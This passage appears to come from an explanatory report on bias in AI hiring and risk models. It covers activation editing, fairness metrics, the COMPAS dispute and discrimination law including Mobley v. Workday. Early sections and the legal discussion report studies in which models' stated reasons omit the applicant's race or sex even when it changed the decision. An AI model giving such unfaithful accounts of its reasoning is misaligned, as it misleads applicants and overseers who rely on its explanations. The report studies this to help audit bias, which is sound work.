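Requiring models to give reasons doesn't reliably make their decisions fairer either. When Tan and colleagues asked for a short explanation before each decision, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 in paired comparisons, though some models improved. Evidence conflicts on whether newer training makes models more open about their biases. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, state their biases much more often. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage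 when they compared QwQ-32B with a related, conventionally trained model on loan applications, as both had the same number of unmentioned biases.

### Finding race inside a model and removing it

Researchers who have a model's weights can ignore its stated reasons and intervene in its calculations. Karvonen and Marks did this with the four open-weight models. They ran each model on short invented scenarios that differed in the person's race, recorded the activations at every layer, and averaged them separately for the Black and white versions. The difference between the two averages is a direction, a pattern of change in the activations that goes with race. They adjusted it for how much each activation value normally varies and scaled it to a length of one. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

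If v is the list of activations for one piece of text and u is the race direction, then v · u measures how far the text lies along that direction. Karvonen and Marks calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages on this measure, and moved every piece of text to it:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, u were (0.6, 0.8) and b were 4. An applicant with activations of (5, 5) would score 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 3 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, 2.6), which scores 4. Applicants of the other race also score 4 after the edit, and differences unrelated to u remain. The researchers made this edit at every layer while the model read the résumé and answered.

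The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than one percentage point in most of the realistic tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The researchers also checked whether the edit had damaged the models, since that could also make them treat everyone alike. Acceptance rates in tests without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A cruder edit, which deleted the direction instead of moving everyone to the midpoint, had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

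Karvonen and Marks found further evidence that the direction represented race by testing résumés without names. They added an alumni network from a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or from a mostly white university, such as Emory. The models favoured the applicants from Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap, even though they had derived the direction from separate scenarios.

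The direction is based on names, so it may still capture social class as well as race. Morla and colleagues found that the class a name suggests closely follows the race it suggests. Karvonen and Marks also left detailed job descriptions out of most of their requests, and they could not edit the commercial models because they did not have the weights.

### When the inside and the decisions disagree

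A direction in a model's activations that tracks race shows that the model represents race, but the model may not use it to decide. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the white name and 10 the Black name.

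The average difference between the two groups' activations nevertheless grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, before falling to about 8 in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added up to 40 times the difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with white names. In some middle layers, the largest additions turned almost all the approvals into rejections. The opposite change had little effect on rejected applications with Black names. Adding differences between two sets of white names, or two sets of Black names, had much less effect, so the result was not just due to changing a name.

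Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing a model's decisions is not enough, because hidden associations could affect those decisions if someone modified the model. This is a reasonable warning about future risk, but the unmodified model treated the two groups almost identically, and adding 40 times the usual difference does not show how it would treat real applicants.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can try to label. It revealed no feature for race, even though the added difference had reversed decisions. An investigator who relied on this tool could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent race.

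Removing a direction can make visible bias worse. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend films, books and games. In Qwen3-32B, they reduced the internal difference between requests from men and women by a factor of 7.8. But the difference between the films recommended to men and women rose from 0.359 to 0.764, on a scale where 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap. Visible differences also rose in the other two cases they measured. These results may not apply to hiring, but they are a reason not to treat a smaller internal difference as proof of equal treatment.

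Edits do not always carry over to new requests, either. Nguyen and Tan reduced Gemma's racial bias by 37% to 57% in simulated admissions and hiring, but their edits to admissions decisions could fail when the format of the request changed. Karvonen and Marks, using different models and a different method, had more success carrying edits over from invented scenarios to real résumés. *DSO* (2025), which proposes another way to edit activations, describes existing methods' bias reductions in LLMs as modest. An investigator would therefore have to test an edit on the wholesaler's own model and instruction before relying on it.

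### When the cause still matters

As Kim and Eisler argue, disparate impact law judges results, so a claimant does not have to explain a model's activations. An investigator who suspects that a name in the input affected the output does not have to explain them either, because she can change the name and run the model again.

The mechanism matters more when the investigator doesn't know what to change. Suppose the wholesaler removes all names and the model still selects fewer women. It may be inferring sex from hobbies and marking women down, or it may be favoring applicants for skills that those hobbies suggest. Tan and colleagues give the example of a robotics club, which could indicate both a male applicant and an interest in technology. To address this problem when testing for ethnic bias, they made versions of résumés that differed only in the language listed, for jobs that did not require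 a particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested.

Editing the model's internals could help separate the two explanations for the wholesaler's gap. If neutralising the gender direction closes the gap and the model otherwise works normally, the model was probably using information about sex. If the gap remains, the hobbies may matter for another reason, or the edit may have missed some of the model's information about sex. Whether using inferred sex counts as disparate treatment is a separate legal question.

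The right remedy also depends on the cause. Deleting one hobby will achieve little if the model can infer sex from several others. An instruction not to discriminate that works in the auditor's short request may fail in the wholesaler's longer one, as such instructions did for Karvonen and Marks.

If the applicant's lawyer has only stated reasons, the model is harder to check than the manager. The lawyer can press the manager on contradictions and ask the manager's colleagues about remarks they heard, but a model has no such colleagues. If she later asks the model why it rejected her client, it generates a new explanation without any record of the original calculation. The model is easier to check than the manager if an investigator can run it again and compare its decisions and explanations for paired applications. With the weights, the investigator can also test inside the model whether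 a suspected cause affects the decision, which nobody can do with a manager. But vendors don't release the weights of the leading commercial models, so a wholesaler that rents one cannot run that test even on its own hiring.

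## Whether there is an agreed standard of an unbiased decision

Changing the name on a résumé tests whether the wholesaler's model treats otherwise identical applications alike. Real applicants differ in more than their names, so the test can't show whether selecting 60 men and 45 women from the 200 applicants was fair. To judge that, an investigator needs to compare the selection with a reference standard, meaning the correct or fair decision. Computer scientists have proposed several such standards, but in most circumstances neither a model nor a manager can meet all of them.

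### Four definitions of a fair model

The simplest standard is equal selection rates, which researchers also call statistical or demographic parity. If D = 1 means that the model selects an applicant, it requires:

P(D = 1 | man) = P(D = 1 | woman)

The wholesaler's model fails this test because it selects 60% of one sex and 45% of the other. Since equal numbers of men and women applied, it would have to select equal numbers of each to pass, whatever their qualifications.

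Equal error rates take qualifications into account. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would do well in the job. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model selects, and the false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects. Both have to be the same for men and women:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, man) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, woman)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, man) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, woman)

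Some researchers require only that a woman who would do well in a sales job have the same chance of an interview as a man who would. They call this standard equality of opportunity.

Calibration concerns the model's score, S:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, man) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, woman)

If 70% of the men who score seven out of ten would do well, the same must be true of the women who score seven. Obermeyer and colleagues used a test of this kind on the hospital's risk scores. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is equal precision (the share of selected applicants who do well). Employers care about precision because it shows how far they can rely on the model's selections.

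Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, instead define fairness to an individual. A decision about a woman is fair if it would have been the same had she been a man. If x stands for everything in her application and D(man) for the decision she would have received as a man, the definition requires:

P(D(man) = 1 | woman, x) = P(D(woman) = 1 | woman, x)

This is more demanding than the test with names. Changing the name on a woman's résumé leaves the rest unchanged, but if she had lived as a man she might also have had different jobs. An investigator needs a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what, to work out which ones. Suppose the men who apply have five years of weekend experience on average and the women three. If women have less because they more often look after children at weekends, a woman with four years would have had about six as a man,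 and the wholesaler's model must treat her four years like a man's six. If the gap arose only because the wholesaler advertised to men and women in different places, she would have had four years either way. The applications look the same in both cases, so the data can't show which causal model is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to choose which alternative worlds to consider.

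Researchers even disagree about whether counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also has equal selection rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal selection rates satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, calls this a misunderstanding in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva replies that for any model with equal selection rates, a critic can find a causal model that fits the data and under which the decisions are unfair to individuals.

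### Why they conflict

Suppose half the men who apply to the wholesaler would do well in the job, but only a fifth of the women would, perhaps because the wholesaler advertised where few experienced saleswomen would look. Of the applicants its model recommends, the same share of men and women would do well. The model also misses the same share of good candidates among men as among women.

| | Men | Women |
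|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do well | 50 | 20 |
| Selected, would do well | 40 | 16 |
| Selected, would do badly | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 20 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |

An unsuitable man is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable woman. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity behind this result. If p is a group's base rate, the share who would do well, PPV is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then:

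FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the men and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the women. If precision is the same in both groups and base rates differ, at least one of the two error rates must also differ, unless the model never selects an unsuitable applicant. The identity follows from counting people in each category, so it holds for a manager's selections too. In this example, the model selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women. The women's rate is 40% of the men's, far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, even though the model is equally precise for both sexes.

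Scores don't avoid the conflict. Mullainathan wrote *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) with Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, and they considered a calibrated score that runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability of doing well. They asked whether unsuitable applicants could have the same average score, x, in both groups, and suitable applicants the same average score, y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so for the wholesaler:

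Men: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

Women: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which would require the model to predict exactly who will do well.

An employer can equalise error rates between groups by using a different cut-off for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a calibrated score. With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings its rates to 26.9% and 26.6%, close to the first group's. But an applicant who scores 0.40 is then accepted from one group and rejected from the other, which many people would call discrimination.

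### The COMPAS dispute

A public argument in 2016 over COMPAS made this conflict widely known. COMPAS is a purpose-built model from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and checked which of those people police had arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

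| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe answered that the score was about equally precise for both groups, and that error rates naturally differ when an unbiased score is applied to groups with different risks. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* also defended COMPAS, arguing that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics. ProPublica replied that Northpointe had adopted the judge's point of view. A judge wants to know how often a high score is right, whereas a defendant who will not reoffend wants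 to know the chance of getting one anyway.

Both sides had figures that supported their case. Chouldechova's identity shows that Northpointe could not have equalized the error rates while keeping precision equal, but it doesn't determine the size of the imbalance that ProPublica found. If precision and false negative rates had both been equal, base rates of 51% and 39% would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data processing that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the error rates, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

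COMPAS did much worse on calibration by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes this as a general problem, because women reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories. A score that ignores sex therefore exaggerates women's risk, so Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. A model may have to consider a protected characteristic to be calibrated.

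Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a calibrated score can easily discriminate. Suppose a bank ignores income and credit history and scores everyone by neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood repay at the same rate, the score is calibrated, yet the bank will turn away every creditworthy person in the poorer, mostly Black areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. This rule is sensible for lenders, but it produces unequal error rates whenever the groups' risks differ.

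In hiring, selection is a benefit, so a false negative harms a good saleswoman who is rejected, while a false positive harms the employer more than the applicant. Equal false negative rates are therefore the standard closest to a rejected woman's complaint, and equal precision is closer to the wholesaler's defence. ProPublica could calculate both measures for COMPAS because COMPAS produces a score for every defendant. Judges do not record a predicted risk for every defendant, so nobody could calculate the same measures for them.

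### When the true answer is biased or missing

Most of these measures depend on Y, the true answer, but the available records may be a poor substitute for it. COMPAS's base rates are based on arrests, not crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially minor ones such as drug use. If that is true of the COMPAS data, some of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests accurately will overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less distorted. An employer that measures staff performance by supervisors' ratings has the same problem, as did the hospital that measured illness by spending.

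The other problem is that nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose the wholesaler hires all 45 women whom its model selected, and 36 of them do well, so the model's precision for women is 80%. Its false negative rate for women could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 55 rejected women would have done well, to 55 / 91, or about 60%, if all of them would have. Running the rejected applications through the model again wouldn't show how any of those women would have sold. The uncertainty would be the same if the manager had made the selection. The hospital study largely avoided this problem because hospitals keep records of patients' health whether or not they select them for extra care.

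Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects training as well as testing. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a screening model trained on the wholesaler's staff estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that someone with résumé X would do well, given that a manager chose them. This differs from P(Y = 1 | X), the chance for anyone with that résumé, if managers noticed things in interviews that the records omit. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is pervasive where earlier decisions screened people in or out.

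*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that whether a model inherits the manager's bias depends on the kind of bias and on how the model is trained. It will typically inherit the bias if it learns to predict her decisions, or if its builders count everyone she rejected as a failure. It may not if it learns from how well the people she hired performed. A manager who hires women only when they are outstanding in the interview leaves records in which women with ordinary résumés do surprisingly well, so a model trained on those records might favour women. Kleinberg and colleagues' threatened recruiter, who hired women only if they interviewed badly, would have the opposite effect. An LLM that has never seen the wholesaler's staff records avoids this distortion, but an investigator still needs the missing outcomes to measure its errors.

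Statisticians can sometimes narrow the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming, in effect, that the records contain everything relevant that the decision-maker saw, and it obtains partial answers without that assumption. Another method uses courts that assign cases to judges at random, because lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed. An employer could do something similar by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, though few employers would want to pay for it.

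*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a further difficulty with human decisions, called the omitted payoff problem. A sentencing judge may care about retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime. Her decision therefore doesn't reveal what she predicted, and an outsider may mistake a different aim for a bad prediction. The wholesaler's manager may likewise reject a promising salesman because she thinks he would annoy the warehouse staff. A screening model avoids this problem because it has a stated target, but the problem remains for an LLM told to find the "strongest candidates".

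### Comparing success among those accepted

Precision is the one measure that an employer can calculate from its own records. Comparing it between groups is one of the oldest ways to look for discrimination by people. The economist Gary Becker proposed this comparison, which is called the outcome test. The reasoning is that if the women a manager hires do better than the men, the manager must have held the women to a higher standard.

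The outcome test is flawed because success rates also depend on how far above the bar people are. Suppose a manager hires everyone with at least a 50% chance of doing well. Of the men who qualify, half have a 95% chance and half a 55% chance, while all the women who qualify have a 65% chance. The men she hires succeed 75% of the time and the women 65%. By the outcome test, she would appear to discriminate against men, although she held everyone to the same bar. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), about the networking site LinkedIn, makes the same objection to using the test in hiring. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found in 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina that this flaw can make the test misleading in practice.

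Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, make part of the idea workable by also comparing selection rates. They prove that if the wholesaler selects a smaller share of women than men, and the women it hires also do better, then women faced a higher bar, provided that success is, roughly, as hard to predict for women as for men. The test can fail when this assumption doesn't hold. In their example, a lender uses a 50% cut-off for everyone but can tell good borrowers from bad ones more easily in one group. It lends to 38% of that group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 50% of the other group, and 62% repay. The combined test wrongly finds discrimination. The assumption held approximately in the data they examined on lending, education and criminal justice. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found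 widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

The combined test works on both managers and models, and it requires only selection rates and the later performance of the people hired. It may be the best test available for a manager, who has no recorded cut-off. An investigator with access to a model's scores can look up the cut-offs for men and women, but still needs performance data to find out whether a score of seven predicts the same performance for both.

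### What is different about general-purpose models

Researchers developed the usual definitions of fairness for systems like COMPAS, which makes one kind of prediction about one kind of person. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that these definitions become intractable for general-purpose models. Such models have too many uses and serve too many populations for a vendor to make them fair for every use and population.

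Without a fixed applicant pool, a measure of bias can mislead even if the model behaves identically everywhere. Suppose a vendor's model always has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. At a firm where half the applicants are suitable, its precision is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.025), or 94%. At a firm where a fifth are suitable, it is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. If the first firm's applicants are mostly men and the second's mostly women, the vendor's combined figures will show a gap in precision between the sexes that may not exist at either firm.

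Open-ended output is even harder to fit into the formulas. If an LLM describes one applicant as "driven" and another as "supportive", someone has to decide how those words affect an applicant's chances before there is a D to count, and no Y would make either word correct. Comments written by human managers have no formula either.

These difficulties affect the vendor more than the wholesaler. Once the wholesaler gives the model one instruction and 200 applications, there is a definite pool of applicants and list of people selected. An investigator can then calculate the same measures as for the manager, with the same missing outcomes. If a vendor advertises its model as unbiased in general, nobody can check that claim as stated.

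### What auditors measure and what people care about

Auditors usually rank disparities by size. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tested whether the public does the same. They had GPT-5.4 play characters who differed in race, gender identity or political views and choose between two actions in everyday situations, such as whether to complete the census online. With 20 characters per group, they measured each disparity as:

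DPD = (highest group's rate) − (lowest group's rate)

The study collected 506 cases with a statistically significant disparity. Then 500 American adults looked at pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and chose which case in each pair more urgently needed review, making 8,010 choices in all.

The size of the disparity hardly predicted people's priorities. The correlation between the two was 0.04 for race, 0.06 for gender identity and 0.26 for political views, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People gave more weight to high stakes, and to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice. The top-ranked case was about socialising before a job interview, while a case in which all the non-binary characters made their own name tags ranked 276th, despite a large disparity.

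The public has no agreed standard either. When several participants saw the same pair, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was what a woman would do. Participants sometimes accepted a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed, which is a good reason not to decide by vote what counts as bias.

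The model invented the characters rather than judging them as applicants, so the results don't show how people would rank disparities in hiring. The researchers also deliberately searched for disparities, rewriting situations that at first showed none, so the 506 cases don't indicate how common such bias is. But the study gives auditors a reason to ask affected people what matters to them before choosing a measure.

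### A disparity that disappears

Wachter and colleagues designed their preferred measure, conditional demographic disparity, for cases in which no one knows the right answer. It compares a protected group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, among applicants who are alike in some respect R:

D_R = (rejected women with R) / (all rejected applicants with R)

A_R = (selected women with R) / (all selected applicants with R)

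Among people who meet a given condition, such as having weekend experience, there is a disparity against women if they make up a larger share of those rejected than of those selected. With no condition applied, women are 55 of the 95 people the wholesaler rejected (58%) and 45 of the 105 it selected (43%).

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of selected |
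|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weekend experience | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 / 18 = 33% | 24 / 72 = 33% |
| Without it | 12 of 40 (30%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 49 / 77 = 64% | 21 / 33 = 64% |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 55 / 95 = 58% | 45 / 105 = 43% |

Men and women with the same experience have the same chance, and women do worse overall only because fewer of them have worked weekends.

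Wachter and colleagues illustrate the effect with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In published figures for six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. When the figures are weighted by department, women make up 40% of rejected applicants and 42% of admitted ones, a slight advantage for women.

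Whether the wholesaler's gap still counts as bias depends on whether weekend experience is a legitimate reason to prefer someone. If most sales happen on Saturdays, it probably is. If the shop floor closes at weekends, the condition only hides the bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which banks refused to lend in minority neighbourhoods. Anyone who compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no racial disparity, because the banks discriminated by neighbourhood.

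The choice of R can therefore decide the result, and the wholesaler has an interest in making that choice. With enough information about its applicants, it could try one factor after another until the gap closed. A claimant could search for a subgroup in which women did badly, and would often find one by chance. Wachter and colleagues want courts and regulators to choose the factors and decide how much disparity is too much, because only they have the democratic legitimacy to do so. This seems right for hiring, although a judge choosing the factors will still depend on the employer to explain what the job requires.

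The arithmetic is the same for a manager's decisions. The table doesn't prove that weekend experience caused the gap, since the decision-maker may have relied on something else correlated with it. An investigator can test that by editing the résumés, but only if a model made the selection.

### The replaced manager as the standard

If people can't agree on what an unbiased decision is, one could ask whether the model is less biased than the person it replaces. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that many policymakers adopt algorithms partly to reduce bias in human decisions, so this comparison is often the practical one. It also prevents critics from judging the model against a hypothetical perfect manager.

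The best evidence comes from courts, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find it mixed. In a 2018 study of bail, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the effect of letting a model decide whom to release. In their simulations, the model could have reduced crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. But Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler tool in wide use, produced more false positives than judges who decided without it. In a randomised trial of that tool with 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it.

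The human standard also varies from person to person. Another study in the same review found that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations while others did worse. A wholesaler with several managers would have to decide whether to compare the model with the average manager, the best one, or whoever had the job before.

Comparing the model with the manager does not avoid the conflict between definitions either. A model might have a smaller gap in selection rates than the manager but a larger gap in false negative rates, and someone would still have to decide which matters more. Even a model that is better than the manager on every measure may discriminate. At the wholesaler, the manager and the model both selected 60 men and 45 women, so the model is no worse than she was by selection rates, but both could still have turned down a woman because of her sex.

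The human baseline can still help an employer decide whether to adopt a model, if the employer measures it before switching. The wholesaler could have its manager and the model assess the same 200 applications separately, see where their selections differ, and interview some of the applicants only one of them selected. The wholesaler, or a regulator with the same access, will find the model easier than the manager to compare with any standard they choose. They can apply a new definition to the model's scores or move its cut-off and count again, but they have only one list of names from the manager. The rejected applicant has neither the scores nor the list, and the employer can answer her complaint with whichever definition of fairness its figures satisfy.

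## How the legal tests for discrimination apply to AI models

A court that hears the rejected woman's complaint applies legal tests, not researchers' definitions of fairness. American judges and legislators developed these tests for supervisors, written exams and diploma requirements. The disparate treatment test is hard to apply to a model because it depends on what somebody intended. Disparate impact suits a model better because it depends on results, but the US government has been withdrawing its support for that test.

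### Whose intent counts

If the wholesaler's manager rejects a woman because of her sex, the manager has the discriminatory intent and the employer is liable for it. With a model, it is harder to identify whose intent matters because so many people contribute to the decision. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* lists the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who choose those data and test the model, and the people who use it. Some systems also draw on different technologies and data sets each time they run, so the people involved can change from one use to the next. The chapter raises this problem for the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional rule that binds government bodies and that the Supreme Court reads as forbidding only intentional discrimination. A claimant who sues a private employer for disparate treatment faces much the same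 problem.

Under the Constitution, knowing about an accidental bias does not turn it into intentional discrimination. The chapter gives the example of Amazon's abandoned résumé model. If Amazon had used the model and an employee had noticed that it kept selecting men, that knowledge would not have made the bias intentional. It would have helped a disparate impact claim, since correcting a known fault is an obvious alternative to leaving it alone. Some scholars would drop the search for intent. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee suggests judging AI by negligence or strict liability, depending on the risk.

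The *McDonnell Douglas* test, the usual method of proof, also works less well here because it is designed to expose a pretext. A wholesaler that followed its model can truthfully say that it rejected the applicant because she scored five out of ten, and cross-examination will reveal little because nobody is hiding another motive.

Disparate treatment law still works when a person wrote the discriminatory rule. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the complaint, one applicant applied again with a later date of birth, changed nothing else, and was offered an interview. This was in effect a correspondence experiment, and it would have been much riskier with a manager who might remember her. The company settled for $365,000.

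The government also alleged intent when it sued Meta in 2022. Meta's algorithms had disproportionately shown Black Facebook users housing advertisements for mostly Black postcodes, and white users advertisements for mostly white postcodes. Meta settled by agreeing to add a second algorithm that rebalances who sees the advertisements, so no court decided whether designing the original system amounted to intentional discrimination.

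A name-swapping test might show that an LLM would have given a woman a better chance had she been a man, which sounds like disparate treatment even though nobody intended it. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) report in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that lawyers usually bring claims about AI as disparate impact, because it is hard to ascribe intent to a model. Some have begun to consider disparate treatment now that reasoning models seem to state their intentions. The experiments on chains of thought suggest that this approach would catch few cases, since models seldom mention the applicant's sex even when it changed the decision. A claimant can therefore bring a disparate treatment claim more easily over a manager's decision than over a model's, even though the model is easier to test.

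### One practice or thousands of judgements

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, but the claimant must normally identify a "particular employment practice" and show that it caused the disparity. Kim and Eisler call this requirement the doctrine's most persistent obstacle and illustrate it with *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011). The women who sued wanted to represent about 1.5 million female employees, and they objected to a system that left pay and promotion largely to local managers. The Supreme Court accepted that leaving decisions to managers' discretion can be an employment practice. But it refused to let the women sue as a class because they had not shown that Wal-Mart's thousands of managers used their discretion in a common way. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

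A company that replaces those managers with one model may lose this protection. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company whose software many employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. Rejections often arrived outside business hours, and one came within an hour of his application. The timing gave him reason to suspect that software was involved, but it didn't point to any particular bias.

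Mobley sued Workday, the software vendor, rather than the employers that used its software. The court decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). Workday could still be liable as the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly given its software the traditional work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

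In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join a collective action, a group lawsuit that each member must opt into. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". Workday argued that employers could switch its AI features on or off and that the effects would vary between employers. Lin answered that nearly every large disparate impact case includes some branches or regions where the policy did less harm, and that statistics can still establish its overall effect. She also cited *Dukes* itself, where the Supreme Court noted that a biased test given to every applicant would be suitable for a class action.

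The applicants could seek a court order to stop the practice because they had allegedly been made to compete on unequal terms and intended to apply again. They didn't have to show that they were qualified or would have got the job. The standard at this first stage is close to whether the allegations are plausible, so the ruling did not find that the software discriminates, or even that it works as Mobley says. Lin left Workday free to present evidence later that its system does not operate in a unified way.

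She also reasoned that if an employer chooses all the criteria and Workday's software merely applies them, Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. By that reasoning, a vendor whose LLM ranks applicants by years of sales experience, as instructed, seems comparable to the spreadsheet maker. But the vendor seems to take part in the decision if the wholesaler tells the LLM only to select the strongest candidates.

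### Where the Workday case stands

In June 2026, the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The following month, Workday failed to get permission to immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed, holding that this part of the law protects employees but not applicants. By September, the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

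On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse the class action and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says its three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the company says each one decides whether to use the features and how to configure them. It also says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. In effect, Workday is arguing that these rejections, like the decisions in *Dukes*, were made separately by many people and cannot be judged together.

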